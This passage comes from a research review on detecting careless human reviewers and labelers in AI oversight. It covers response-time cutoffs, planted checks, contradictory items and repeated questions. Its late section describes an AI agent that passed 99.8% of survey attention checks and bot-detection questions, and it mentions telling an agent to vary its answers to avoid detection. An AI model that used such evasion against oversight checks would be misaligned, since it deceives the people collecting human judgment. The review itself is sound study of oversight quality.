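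Goldhammer and colleagues did not control how long people took, so they can't show that extra time caused the better results. Motivated people may take longer and also think harder. The OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* uses time on task to measure disengagement in the same testing program, and finds that disengaged people were much less likely to answer correctly. Longer times may therefore go with better results in problem solving partly because some people gave up early.

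### Would the inference survive careless reviewers?

In most of these studies, people had little chance to be careless. They were either answering an interviewer, by phone or in person, or were students taking part in an experiment. Many of the questions were also only one line long. Few answers were careless, so a quick answer was usually sincere.

A quick answer can be much more likely to be careless where carelessness is common. Suppose 60% of attentive answers and 90% of careless ones arrive within two seconds. If 2% of all answers are careless, about 3% of the quick ones are, but if 40% are careless, half of the quick ones are. The 40% figure is realistic for unsupervised work, since about 39% of respondents in Rettig and Blom's web survey missed the hidden instruction.

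The usual data cleaning doesn't separate confident quick answers from careless ones. Researchers often drop response times more than two standard deviations from the mean. Because some responses are very slow, they raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so the rule is more likely to exclude answers from people who stopped to chat than from people who clicked without reading.

A stable answer doesn't show that a reviewer was careful either. Bassili and Fletcher treated an answer as firm if the person stuck to it, and Koriat and Adiv looked at whether people repeated their answers. A reviewer who approves everything without looking would be fast and give the same answer every time, so their approvals would look like firm views by both measures.

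Attitude research also mostly concerns things people already know about, such as cockroaches or the death penalty. People can have a ready opinion of these, but not of a code change that an agent produced a minute ago. A reviewer can bring general expectations to the change, such as trust in the agent, but they can't judge the change itself until they have read it.

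## How fast is too fast to have read the item?

Some response times are too short for the reviewer to have read the item. Survey researchers call answering that quickly "speeding." Testing researchers use a similar term, "rapid guessing," for answering too fast to have attempted the problem. Researchers in both fields usually set a cutoff and treat any faster answer as careless.

### Ways to set a cutoff

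The simplest cutoff is the number of words in the item times a reading time per word. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, use 300 milliseconds per word, which is slower than the roughly 200 that college students need to read with comprehension. For a 40-word approval request, the cutoff is 12 seconds at 300 milliseconds per word and 8 seconds at 200.

An expert may legitimately answer faster than both cutoffs. Approval requests tend to repeat the same wording around a short command, and someone who has seen that wording a hundred times needs to read only the part that changed. If that part is six words long, the cutoff falls to 1.8 seconds. A supervisor could count only the words that are new to the reviewer. But 12 seconds can also be too short. In Wauters's game, the evidence that a command was dangerous was in the log above the prompt, which a word count of the prompt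 leaves out.

Another cutoff is a fraction of the typical time for the same item. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2014), in *The Impact of Speeding on Data Quality*, flagged people who answered a survey page more than 30%, 40% or 50% faster than the median. In a German election survey of 1,153 people, these rules flagged an average of 22%, 15% and 8% of respondents per page. This method requires no assumption about how fast people read, but it depends on most people being careful. If most developers click through a 40-word request in three seconds, the 50% rule sets the cutoff at 1.5 seconds and flags hardly anyone.

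Test researchers often set the cutoff at the lowest point of a dip in the distribution of response times. When some people guess and others work on the problem, the distribution may have an early peak for the guesses and a later one for the real attempts, with a dip between them. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, note that finding this point by hand takes a lot of time and that two observers may choose different points. Some items also have no dip, especially those where real attempts are quick too.

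A last approach uses accuracy to set the cutoff. The researcher sorts the answers to one question from fastest to slowest and tracks the share that are correct so far. With four options, this share should stay near 25%, the chance level, among the guesses and then rise. The cutoff is the time at which the rise begins. This can work without a visible dip, but the researcher has to know the right answers.

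### Do fast survey answers look careless?

Zhang and Conrad applied their cutoff to 5,523 members of a Dutch online panel who answered 54 questions on politics and values. On average, people sped on 15.4 questions. Many sped throughout the survey. Of the quarter who sped most often in the first half, 65% were also in the top quarter in the second half.

To see whether persistent speeders (those in the top quarter in both halves) were careless, the researchers looked at straightlining, which means giving the same answer to every item in a series. Of the survey's eight suitable grids of items, persistent speeders straightlined on an average of 1.9, compared with 1.0 for everyone else.

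The clearest evidence comes from a grid of eight statements about immigration, some favorable and some hostile. Few people who read them could sincerely agree with all eight. Among respondents who sped through this grid, 32.4% gave every statement the same answer, compared with 0.9% of the others. On a grid about when mothers should work, where identical answers could easily be sincere, the figures were 49.6% and 26.9%.

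Persistent speeders still varied their answers on about six of the eight grids. They may have read those grids or clicked at random, which also produces varied answers.

Careless answers could still do little harm to a survey's results. In *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) removed fast answers from nine online surveys and checked whether the findings changed. The distributions of answers stayed the same. In models that explained people's answers, the coefficients moved by about one standard error on average and rarely by more than two. The researchers conclude that speeding mostly adds some random noise, which weakens correlations.

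This stability is partly arithmetic. If 8% of answers are too fast, and "yes" is ten percentage points less common among them than among the rest, removing them changes the overall share of "yes" answers by only 0.8 points. The fast answers could therefore be much worse than the others without changing the survey's conclusions.

An oversight program can rely on the same arithmetic only where it averages many judgments whose errors are random. A careless approval takes effect individually, so later careful ones can't cancel it out.

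### Flagging people or flagging answers?

Greszki and colleagues' finding that individuals' behavior varied considerably within a survey is compatible with the steady speeders in the Dutch panel. Some people speed much more than others, but even among the heaviest speeders in the first half of the Dutch survey, about a third were no longer in the top quarter in the second half.

Testing research gives a reason to flag single answers. In 1997, Schnipke and Scrams studied timed, high-stakes tests and found rapid guesses near the end, when people were running out of time. *Testing the within state distribution in mixture models* describes their analysis as the earliest to treat response times as a mixture of guessing and real attempts. Wise and Kong (2005) studied low-stakes tests without time pressure and found rapid guesses throughout, which were about as accurate as random answers.

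Wise and Kong also scored each person's effort as the share of items on which that person took longer than the cutoff. Someone who took longer on 40 of 50 items scores 0.8. A common rule counts people as engaged only if they score above 0.9. Welling and colleagues used simulated tests to compare ways of correcting for guesses when estimating differences in ability between groups. Removing individual fast answers worked well, but adjusting only for each person's overall effort was not enough. A supervisor who discarded a reviewer's whole session because of some fast clicks would also lose the good work in it.

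Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, argues that very short response times show disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. The cause isn't always laziness. Wise's account includes people who glance at a question, see that they can't answer it and guess. A rater who can't tell which of two proofs is sound may do the same.

### What "chance" means for approvals

Guessers can be right more or less often than the number of options would suggest. In one set of four-option questions, rapid guessers preferred the middle options. They were right 33% of the time when the correct answer was B and 14% when it was D.

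Approvals have a much larger bias of this kind. Because most actions are harmless, a reviewer who approves without looking is nearly always right, so accuracy never falls to 50%, even among the fastest answers. A supervisor could instead compare how often reviewers approve harmful and harmless actions when they answer quickly. Below some response time, the two approval rates may be the same, which would mean that the answers no longer depend on the action. This comparison requires enough actions that the supervisor knows are harmful, which planted checks can provide.

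### How often do cutoffs misclassify answers?

To measure a cutoff's errors, researchers need another way to tell which answers were guesses. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2025) used choice reaction time, which is how long a person takes to press the key that matches a simple signal. Someone who answers a vocabulary question faster than that has almost certainly not thought about the word.

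Against this standard, nine ways of setting a cutoff misclassified between 8.0% and 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers and between 8.7% and 16.4% of answers from other students. All nine made more errors by missing guesses than by flagging real attempts. The researchers measured reaction time in a separate task and later noted that the standard probably identified only completely thoughtless guesses. Students who glanced at a word before guessing would have counted as engaged.

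A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers create the guesses themselves. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for identifying rapid guesses across 4,680 sets of simulated conditions. Real attempts typically took 1.8 seconds. Guesses typically took 0.09 seconds in some conditions, as if people clicked without looking, and 0.67 seconds in others, as if they glanced first.

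The table shows the results when guesses made up 10% of answers. The first figure in each cell is the share of guesses the method missed, and the second is the share of real attempts it wrongly flagged. Both are calculated from the study's averages.

| Where the cutoff goes | Guesses without looking | Guesses after a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible cutoff | 13% / 0.2% | 56% / 0.4% |
| Lowest point of a fitted two-group curve | 17% / 0.1% | 67% / 0.1% |
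| Point that balances the two kinds of error | 11% / 1.2% | 46% / 5% |
| Point where accuracy leaves chance | 26% / 2.3% | 59% / 2.1% |
| Dip in the observed times, found automatically | 16% / 0.1% | Almost never found |
| Lowest point of a fitted curve of log times | 20% / 0% | Rarely found |

Holopainen and colleagues judge the fitted two-group curve the best method overall. When people glanced before guessing, it misclassified 6.7% of all answers, but a supervisor who flagged nothing would have misclassified only 10%, and the method still missed two thirds of the guesses. An 8% error rate in a real test can be similarly unimpressive if guesses are rare.

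The fitted curve's flags are reliable, since only about 3% of the answers it flagged were real attempts. The cutoff that balanced the two kinds of error caught more guesses, but about 45% of its flags were wrong. The fitted curve is the better choice if a flag leads to an accusation or lost pay. If a flag leads only to a second look, the more sensitive cutoff may be better despite its false alarms.

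Another weakness of the accuracy method is that it produced a plausible cutoff 13.6% of the time in simulated data with no guesses, while the other methods almost never did. A supervisor who used it on a fully attentive team could wrongly flag people for guessing.

Cutoffs miss some guesses because of how the researchers set up the simulation. In the conditions with a glance, guessing times varied so much that a quarter of guesses took longer than a typical real attempt. Holopainen and colleagues acknowledge that such slow answers might be better described as partial engagement. If guessing times varied as little as real attempt times, only about 2% of guesses would be that slow, and cutoffs would probably do better.

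These methods also need a lot of data. The simulation used 500 or 2,500 answers to each question, but an approval request usually gets one answer from one person. A supervisor would have to pool similar requests, such as every request to run a test suite, and the pooled requests would still vary in length and risk.

### Giving each answer a probability

A cutoff treats an answer just above it as careful and one just below it as careless. A mixture model instead estimates how likely each answer is to be careless. Let $\pi$ be the share of careless answers, and let $f_C(t)$ and $f_A(t)$ describe how common a response time $t$ is among careless and attentive answers. Then

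$$P(\text{careless} \mid t) = \frac{\pi f_C(t)}{\pi f_C(t) + (1-\pi) f_A(t)}.$$

If response times follow the distributions in Holopainen and colleagues' simulation, and 10% of answers are guesses made after a glance, an answer given after 0.3 seconds has a 95% chance of being a guess. The chance is about 50% at 0.5 seconds, 30% at 0.6 seconds and 3% at 1.8 seconds. A supervisor could recheck answers with a chance near 50% and leave those near 3% alone.

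*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this kind for questionnaires, based on the answers as well as the response times. The model allows a person to be attentive on one screen and careless on the next, and it allows attentiveness to vary with the person's usual speed and with the trait that the questionnaire measures.

The model rests on several assumptions:

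- Careless people answer quickly, because they skip the work of reading and judging.
- Careless answers do not reflect the person's real views or traits. They don't have to be random, so the model can handle straightlining and other patterns.
- Attentive people answer faster when an item clearly does or doesn't describe them, and slower when they are close to the border between two answers.

The assumption about attentive people is especially useful for telling conviction from carelessness. Someone who is very sociable should agree quickly that they enjoy parties, so the model predicts a fast answer to that item. A fast answer that doesn't fit the person's other answers is more suspicious.

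*Faking in high stakes personality assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) applies the same idea to people who present themselves favorably on some items and honestly on others. Its model also uses response times to help separate the strategies.

A mixture model can still give a precise probability that is wrong. It finds two clusters of response times, and the researcher decides what they mean. If a team includes a few experts who recognize most items at a glance, the model may treat their answers as the careless group. Welling and colleagues add that these models need large samples and heavy computation, sometimes fail to reach a solution, and depend on assumptions about the shape of the time distributions. For these reasons, researchers mostly use cutoffs.

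### People who are slow and inattentive

All of these methods look for careless answers among the fast ones. In *Racing the Clock*, Read, Wolters and Berinsky (2021) argue that this overlooks people who are slow because they are distracted. Their method condenses the time each person spent on each question into a smaller set of patterns that capture 80% of the variation. An algorithm then sorts people with similar patterns into three groups. The researchers inspected the groups before naming them.

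The main analysis covered 2,517 people who took a US survey in 2016.

| Group | People | Mean total time | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and inattentive | 1,168 | 13.6 minutes | Rushes, especially on long questions |
| Attentive | 987 | 14.7 minutes | Takes longer on more complex questions |
| Slow and inattentive | 362 | 98.5 minutes | Erratic, often slow on some questions and rushed on others |

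The fast and attentive groups differed by only about a minute in mean total time. The main difference was that attentive people slowed down on questions that required more effort. A supervisor who looked only at a reviewer's average session length could easily miss this.

More than 40% of the slow group left the survey for at least ten minutes at some point, while no one in the attentive group did. In a later survey, slow respondents also wrote shorter and poorer answers to an open question, which suggests that many of them weren't using the extra time to think.

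Other evidence supports the grouping. People in the attentive group were more likely to pass attention checks and responded more strongly to a classic experiment in which the wording of a choice affects what people prefer. But when the researchers repeated that experiment in 2019, the results were too noisy to show a statistical difference between the groups. Read and colleagues also acknowledge that some people who answer slowly may be attentive but find the questions hard.

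This method requires everyone to answer the same questions, so it would suit a batch of test items that every labeler completes but would not work directly on a moderation queue where each person sees different posts.

A time cutoff can't catch reviewers who answer slowly without paying attention. If a reviewer answers in less time than they would need to read the relevant words, the supervisor can conclude that they did not read the item, but a longer time shows only that they could have read it.

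### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Young people are much more likely to fall below a cutoff. In the Dutch panel, more than 40% of people aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with fewer than 5% of those aged 65 and over. In the German election survey, the 50% rule flagged 12% of the youngest group and 2% of people aged 60 and over.

Greszki and colleagues tried comparing each person with the median for their own age group. The flagging rates became more even, at 8.6% for the youngest and about 6% for the oldest. The adjustment is fairer if young people just read faster, but it hides a real difference if they are careless more often.

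The evidence is mixed on whether speed cutoffs should depend on age. Greszki and colleagues infer that the 30% and 40% rules discarded valid answers from young, educated people, based on the ages and education levels of the people whose answers they removed. But Zhang and Conrad found no sign that the link between speeding and straightlining was weaker among the young, and they see no reason to adjust the cutoff for age.

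Zhang and Conrad suggest a shorter cutoff for educated people, because their fast answers were a weaker sign of carelessness. Among men with only primary schooling, persistent speeders straightlined on about 3.1 times as many grids as other respondents. Among men with a university education, the ratio was only about 1.3. An oversight program could apply the same reasoning to reviewers with proven expertise.

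Language affects the errors too. In the Finnish vocabulary test, the worst method misclassified 16.4% of answers from students who spoke other languages, compared with at most 9.6% for Finnish speakers. The methods missed more guesses than they wrongly flagged, so these extra errors weren't necessarily false accusations. A cutoff that suits fluent readers may be too short for someone working in a second language, who could click after a few seconds without having had time to read. Holopainen and colleagues therefore recommend methods that account for both the person and the item.

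Before using a cutoff, a supervisor could check how accurate the flagged answers are within each group of reviewers. If fast answers from younger reviewers are as accurate as their slower ones on items of similar difficulty, the cutoff would penalize them for reading quickly.

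## What do planted checks and answer patterns add to timing?

Response time limits how much a reviewer can have read, but it doesn't show whether their answer depended on the item. Several other methods test that more directly. *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) divides measures of attention into two kinds. Direct measures are added to the survey to catch careless people, such as a question with an obvious right answer. Indirect measures use data the survey already collects, such as response times and patterns of answers.

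### Questions that dictate the answer

An instructed-response item tells people which answer to choose. In one example from *Comparing types of attentiveness measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023), respondents read that the researchers want to be sure an attentive person is answering, and are asked to mark "Strongly disagree" for the next statement. Anyone who marks something else seems not to have read the instruction.

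A careless person can pass a planted check by luck. On a five-point scale, someone clicking at random passes one time in five, and someone who marks "Strongly disagree" for every item always passes a check that asks for that answer.

Attentive people can fail a planted check because they choose not to comply. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, estimate that 61% of those who failed such an item did so deliberately. Some respondents found the checks controlling or annoying, and more respondents passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. Failure is still some evidence of carelessness, since Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021), in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, found that people who failed were also more likely to speed, straightline and give inconsistent answers.

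Researchers disagree about whether planted checks do harm. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that the checks turn a cooperative exchange into a contest, in which people skim each question for a trick and spend even less time on the real ones. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, found no evidence in two studies with 816 people that the checks changed answers to an established management questionnaire. Neither paper studied people who face such checks every working day, as an oversight reviewer might.

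Another weakness of instructed-response items in oversight is that they show only whether a reviewer read the text. A reviewer can follow the instruction "please reject this one" without judging anything. A planted check requires judgment because it looks like ordinary work and the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with it.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have long used a planted check called threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to before airport screening, citing the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

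The system typically adds a fake threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further. The system records each screener's catch rate, which is the share of these planted threats that they detect. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

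In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They tested how reliable the scores were, meaning how much of the variation between screeners reflected real differences in performance rather than chance. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and calculated how well the scores on the two halves matched.

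On average, a screener had to see 125 fake threats before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the individual, and 481 for 0.9. Reliability grew as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

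$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Doubling the number of checks from 125 to 250 therefore raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

These numbers would be hard to reach in most oversight work. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 7,400 bags to see 214 planted threats. At the same rate, a developer who answers 50 approval prompts a day would need about 148 working days to see as many planted checks.

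Planted checks can identify a reviewer who isn't looking at all much faster than they can rank reviewers who are. If an attentive reviewer catches 80% of planted checks and the checks are equally difficult, the chance of missing five in a row is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. A reviewer who approves everything will miss all five, and at the airport's rate they will reach the fifth check after about 170 items.

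Measuring skill and detecting inattention call for different checks. Buser and colleagues found that scores became less reliable as screeners improved. By the last half-year, when the average catch rate was above 90%, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 fake threats, up from 93 in the first half-year. Scores can't rank people by skill when nearly everyone catches nearly everything, so the researchers recommend replacing the easiest images. But easy checks are better for detecting inattention. An attentive reviewer may lack the skill to see a subtle bug, while missing an obvious one suggests that they didn't look.

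### Do planted checks predict performance on real threats?

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners who scored higher on fake threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Earlier evidence was weaker. One study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

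Screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real ones, perhaps because some fakes are easy to recognize. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag.

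A reviewer could therefore pass these checks by learning what the fakes look like. If every planted command in a coding tool mentions a file that isn't in the project, a developer may learn to spot the odd file name and approve everything else without reading it.

If only caught threats count, a screener can also score 100% by flagging every bag. The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. An oversight program can measure false alarms by planting items known to be harmless alongside the harmful ones.

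Planted checks may also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of similar shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted target, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the targets in the ordinary trials. But when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. If all of a company's planted checks involve deleted files, reviewers could score well on them and still miss an agent that leaks passwords.

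### People who support opposite policies

Writing good planted checks takes work, and somebody has to know the right answers. Contradictory item pairs avoid this. In a survey, the researcher asks about two positions that a person can't sensibly hold together and looks for people who agree with both.

Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, used two such pairs in the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey run by the polling firm YouGov. In the first pair, one item proposed always allowing abortion as a matter of choice, and the other proposed making it illegal in all circumstances. In the second, one item proposed putting 10% more police on the street, and the other proposed 10% fewer. Before releasing the data, YouGov removed people who sped through the survey, straightlined heavily, skipped too many questions or wrote nonsense in open-ended answers. In 2022 it dropped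 about 6,000 of 92,000 people.

Among those who remained, 4% to 6% supported both sides of a given pair, depending on the year. In 2020 and 2022, about 2% did so on both pairs, and another 7% to 8% did so on only one.

People who contradicted themselves twice finished the survey 7 to 8 minutes sooner than people who did so once, who finished only 2 to 3 minutes sooner than people who never did. Those with two contradictions were also much more likely to give the same answer to every item in a later grid. About 60% of them returned for a follow-up survey, compared with more than 85% of the people who never contradicted themselves. Two contradictions are therefore fairly strong evidence of carelessness, while one could easily be a slip. Blatte and Schaffner couldn't tell whether people with one contradiction were paying attention only some of the time or whether the measure was just noisy.

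An attentive person might misread one of the two items, or might dislike current policy enough to accept a change in either direction. Blatte and Schaffner think the second explanation is unlikely for topics as familiar as abortion and policing.

Careless people often pass this check. Someone who answers at random supports both sides of a pair a quarter of the time, so two pairs catch them with probability $1-0.75^2$, or 44%. If they instead give one answer to a whole grid, and are equally likely to choose "support" or "oppose", two pairs catch them 75% of the time. Blatte and Schaffner conclude that their method finds between 44% and 75% of inattentive respondents, but it never catches someone who opposes everything.

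Removing the people who contradicted themselves hardly changed the estimated vote in the full sample, but it mattered far more in small groups. Of the 839 people in the 2022 survey who said they were transgender, 29% had contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the rate in the whole sample. Removing them widened Biden's lead over Trump in the group from 59 points to 69. Blatte and Schaffner think some of these people had chosen "yes" by mistake when asked if they were transgender.

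Rare labels in oversight have the same problem. Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs contain dangerous instructions, attentive labelers always recognize them, and 5% of labels come from people who choose "dangerous" or "safe" at random. Of every 10,000 labels, about 250 careless ones and 95 attentive ones will be "dangerous". More than 70% of the "dangerous" labels will therefore be careless, even though 95% of all labels are careful.

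### Does pointing out the contradiction help?

In the 2021 survey, Blatte and Schaffner ran an experiment on people who had said they supported both more and fewer police. They showed a random group of them the two conflicting answers and asked whether they had intended to support both. The others continued without interruption. The researchers hoped the prompt would show people that someone was checking and make them more careful.

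The prompt had no detectable effect. Both groups spent nearly the same time on the pages that followed. A few pages later, 33% of those who had seen the prompt contradicted themselves on abortion, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. Blatte and Schaffner note that everyone in the experiment had passed YouGov's screens, so people who pay less attention might respond differently.

When asked directly, 53% said they had meant both answers and 47% said they had not. Blatte and Schaffner see the 47% as support for their measure, since these people took back an answer they had given seconds earlier. The 53% are harder to interpret, because some may have meant both answers and others may have been defending a careless click. People answering the prompt at random would also produce a nearly even split.

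### Runs of identical answers

Straightlining is the easiest pattern to look for, since it needs no extra questions. Checking for it detects people who have settled on one answer and stopped reading.

The value of an answer pattern as evidence depends on how an attentive person would answer. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 50 in a row about 36% of the time. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

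The same pattern is much more informative when a rater compares pairs of answers whose left-right order is random. An attentive rater should pick the left answer about half the time, so the chance of picking it every time in a given set of ten comparisons is about one in a thousand. But a careless rater can avoid suspicion by alternating sides or clicking at random.

Someone who gives the same answer throughout may still pass other checks. Blatte and Schaffner cite a 2020 Pew Research Center study in which up to 4% of a panel expressed approval or support no matter what they were asked. Of all the respondents Pew classified as bogus, 84% passed its traditional attention checks.

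### Showing the same item again

A supervisor can also repeat an item later and see whether the reviewer gives the same answer. This detects reviewers who answer almost at random, even when nobody knows the right answer.

Jenke and King studied repeated questions in a large set of online surveys. Most of the surveys asked people to choose between two options, such as hypothetical political candidates, described by lists of attributes. The same choice appeared again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. In an earlier experiment with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned noticing a repeat.

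About half of the people who took around two seconds changed their answer, as often as if they had flipped coins. The rate fell to 22% among those who took about ten seconds and stayed at that level for those who took longer. Slower people might simply have been more conscientious, so Jenke and King also assigned time limits at random. About 50% of people given two seconds changed their answer, compared with 26% of those given six seconds, which shows that answering too fast was a cause of the inconsistency.

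This suggests a way to set a time cutoff when no right answers are available. A supervisor could repeat a sample of comparisons and find the response time below which people agree with themselves no more often than they would by chance. The supervisor should swap the order of the two options the second time, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the left one will look perfectly consistent.

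Attentive people also change their answers, which limits what one repeat can reveal. If a person chooses one of two options with probability $p$ each time, independently, they will give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. Someone who chooses an answer seven times out of eight will therefore contradict themselves 22% of the time. Jenke and King think that much of this variation is unavoidable in human decision-making. The amount of variation also depends on the question. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their position on a long, complicated question about environmental regulation. Repeats therefore work best on items that an attentive person would find clear.

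### Asking for a reason or a confidence rating

Asking reviewers to explain a decision should expose those who have nothing specific to say about the item, but it may not reliably separate careful reviewers from careless ones. An expert who recognizes a problem at a glance may struggle to put it into words, and someone working in a second language may write very little, while a careless reviewer can write "looks fine" under anything.

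They can also have an AI write the explanation. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that asking participants to justify their answers was the best practice until recently, because researchers expected to spot automated replies easily. Language models can now write plausible justifications. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have used AI, but a fluent explanation is no longer good evidence that the person who submitted it looked at the item.

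A confidence rating is quicker to give and easier to fake, since a careless reviewer can click "very sure" every time. An attentive reviewer may report low confidence because the item is difficult. The moving-dots experiment suggested that even honest ratings partly repeat what the response time shows.

### Combining a check with response time

Suppose 10% of judgments are careless. Suppose also that 80% of careless judgments and 15% of attentive ones are fast. Of 1,000 judgments, 80 will be careless and fast, and 135 will be attentive and fast. The probability that a fast judgment is careless is therefore 80/215, or about 37%.

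Now suppose the supervisor also has the result of a planted check that careless reviewers fail 80% of the time and attentive ones 10% of the time. Assume that the reviewer was in the same state during the check as during the judgment, and that within each group, fast and slow reviewers are equally likely to fail. Among the fast judgments, 64 careless ones and 13.5 attentive ones will come with a failed check. The probability that a fast judgment was careless therefore rises to 83% after a failed check and falls to 12% after a passed one.

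The same result follows from multiplying the initial odds by a ratio for each signal:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.80}{0.15}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}\approx 4.7,$$

and odds of 4.7 to 1 correspond to 83%. If only 2% of judgments were careless, the same two signals would give just 47%.

A repeated item changes the estimate less. If careless people change their answer half the time and attentive people 22% of the time, a changed answer raises the probability that a fast judgment was careless from 37% to 57%, and a consistent answer lowers it to 28%.

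Multiplying the ratios works only if the signals are independent within each group. The correlation that Gummer and colleagues found between failing checks and speeding doesn't by itself violate this assumption, because carelessness could cause both. The assumption is violated if, among attentive people, those who work fast are more likely to fail checks, perhaps because they skim instructions. The table keeps the overall failure rates at 80% and 10% but changes who fails.

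| Who fails the check | Fast and failed | Fast and passed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure unrelated to speed within each group | 83% careless | 12% careless |
| Fast attentive reviewers fail 30% of the time | 61% careless | 14% careless |
| Only fast reviewers ever fail | 47% careless | 0% careless |

In the last row, the check mostly duplicates the information in the response time, so a failure adds little. A supervisor who assumed the two were independent would be 83% confident in accusations of carelessness that are wrong more than half the time.

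Repeated checks can mislead in the same way. If failures are independent, two failures raise the probability that a fast judgment was careless to 97%. But if the 10% of attentive reviewers who fail are people who refuse every check on principle, they will all fail the second check too, while some careless reviewers will pass it by luck. The probability after two failures is then only 79%, which is lower than after one. Using different kinds of check reduces this risk.

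### AI respondents that pass the checks

All of these calculations assume that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own and gives coherent answers. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and also got past logic puzzles and questions designed to expose nonhuman respondents.

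This shows what an AI agent can do, but not how many survey respondents are AI agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later papers overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also co-written by Prolific employees, that found no such infiltration yet. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says many apparent bots are people abroad who know little English and answer surveys for money.

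Unusually consistent answers may reveal that some respondents are AI. Jenke and King used the AI model Claude to simulate 1,500 people and asked them the same repeated questions as their human participants. The simulated people changed their answers much less often than the humans did. A supervisor might therefore be suspicious of a rater who is almost perfectly consistent on close calls, although someone could tell an agent to vary its answers.

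In oversight work, the more likely problem is a real reviewer who pastes each item into a chatbot and copies its verdict. That reviewer could pass nearly every planted check with reasonable-looking response times. The verdicts may even be more accurate than the reviewer's own would be. But the system is supposed to collect human judgment and isn't getting it, and if the chatbot has the same blind spots as the AI it is checking, the errors that matter most will get through.

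## How do speed and pay affect labelers and content moderators?

Paid labelers often earn a fixed amount per item, so rushing raises their hourly pay, whereas survey respondents who rush mostly gain free time. Content moderators usually work in shifts, and many have to meet one target for speed and another for how often an auditor agrees with them.

### Making careless work as slow as careful work

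Mechanical Turk is Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Kittur, Chi and Suh paid workers there 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements (*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, 2008). Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless. Some workers wrote only "None", and some pasted the same sentence under every article. Some of the articles, such as "Germany" and "Hinduism", were long, but workers finished 64 of the ratings in less than a minute, probably too little time to read the article. The researchers flagged 58.6% of ratings as suspect because of the comment, the time or both. Eight people produced 73% of the flagged ratings.

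In a second experiment, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords. The researchers could check these answers, and they designed the questions so that making up believable answers would take as much effort as doing the work.

| | Rating and comment only | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
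| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

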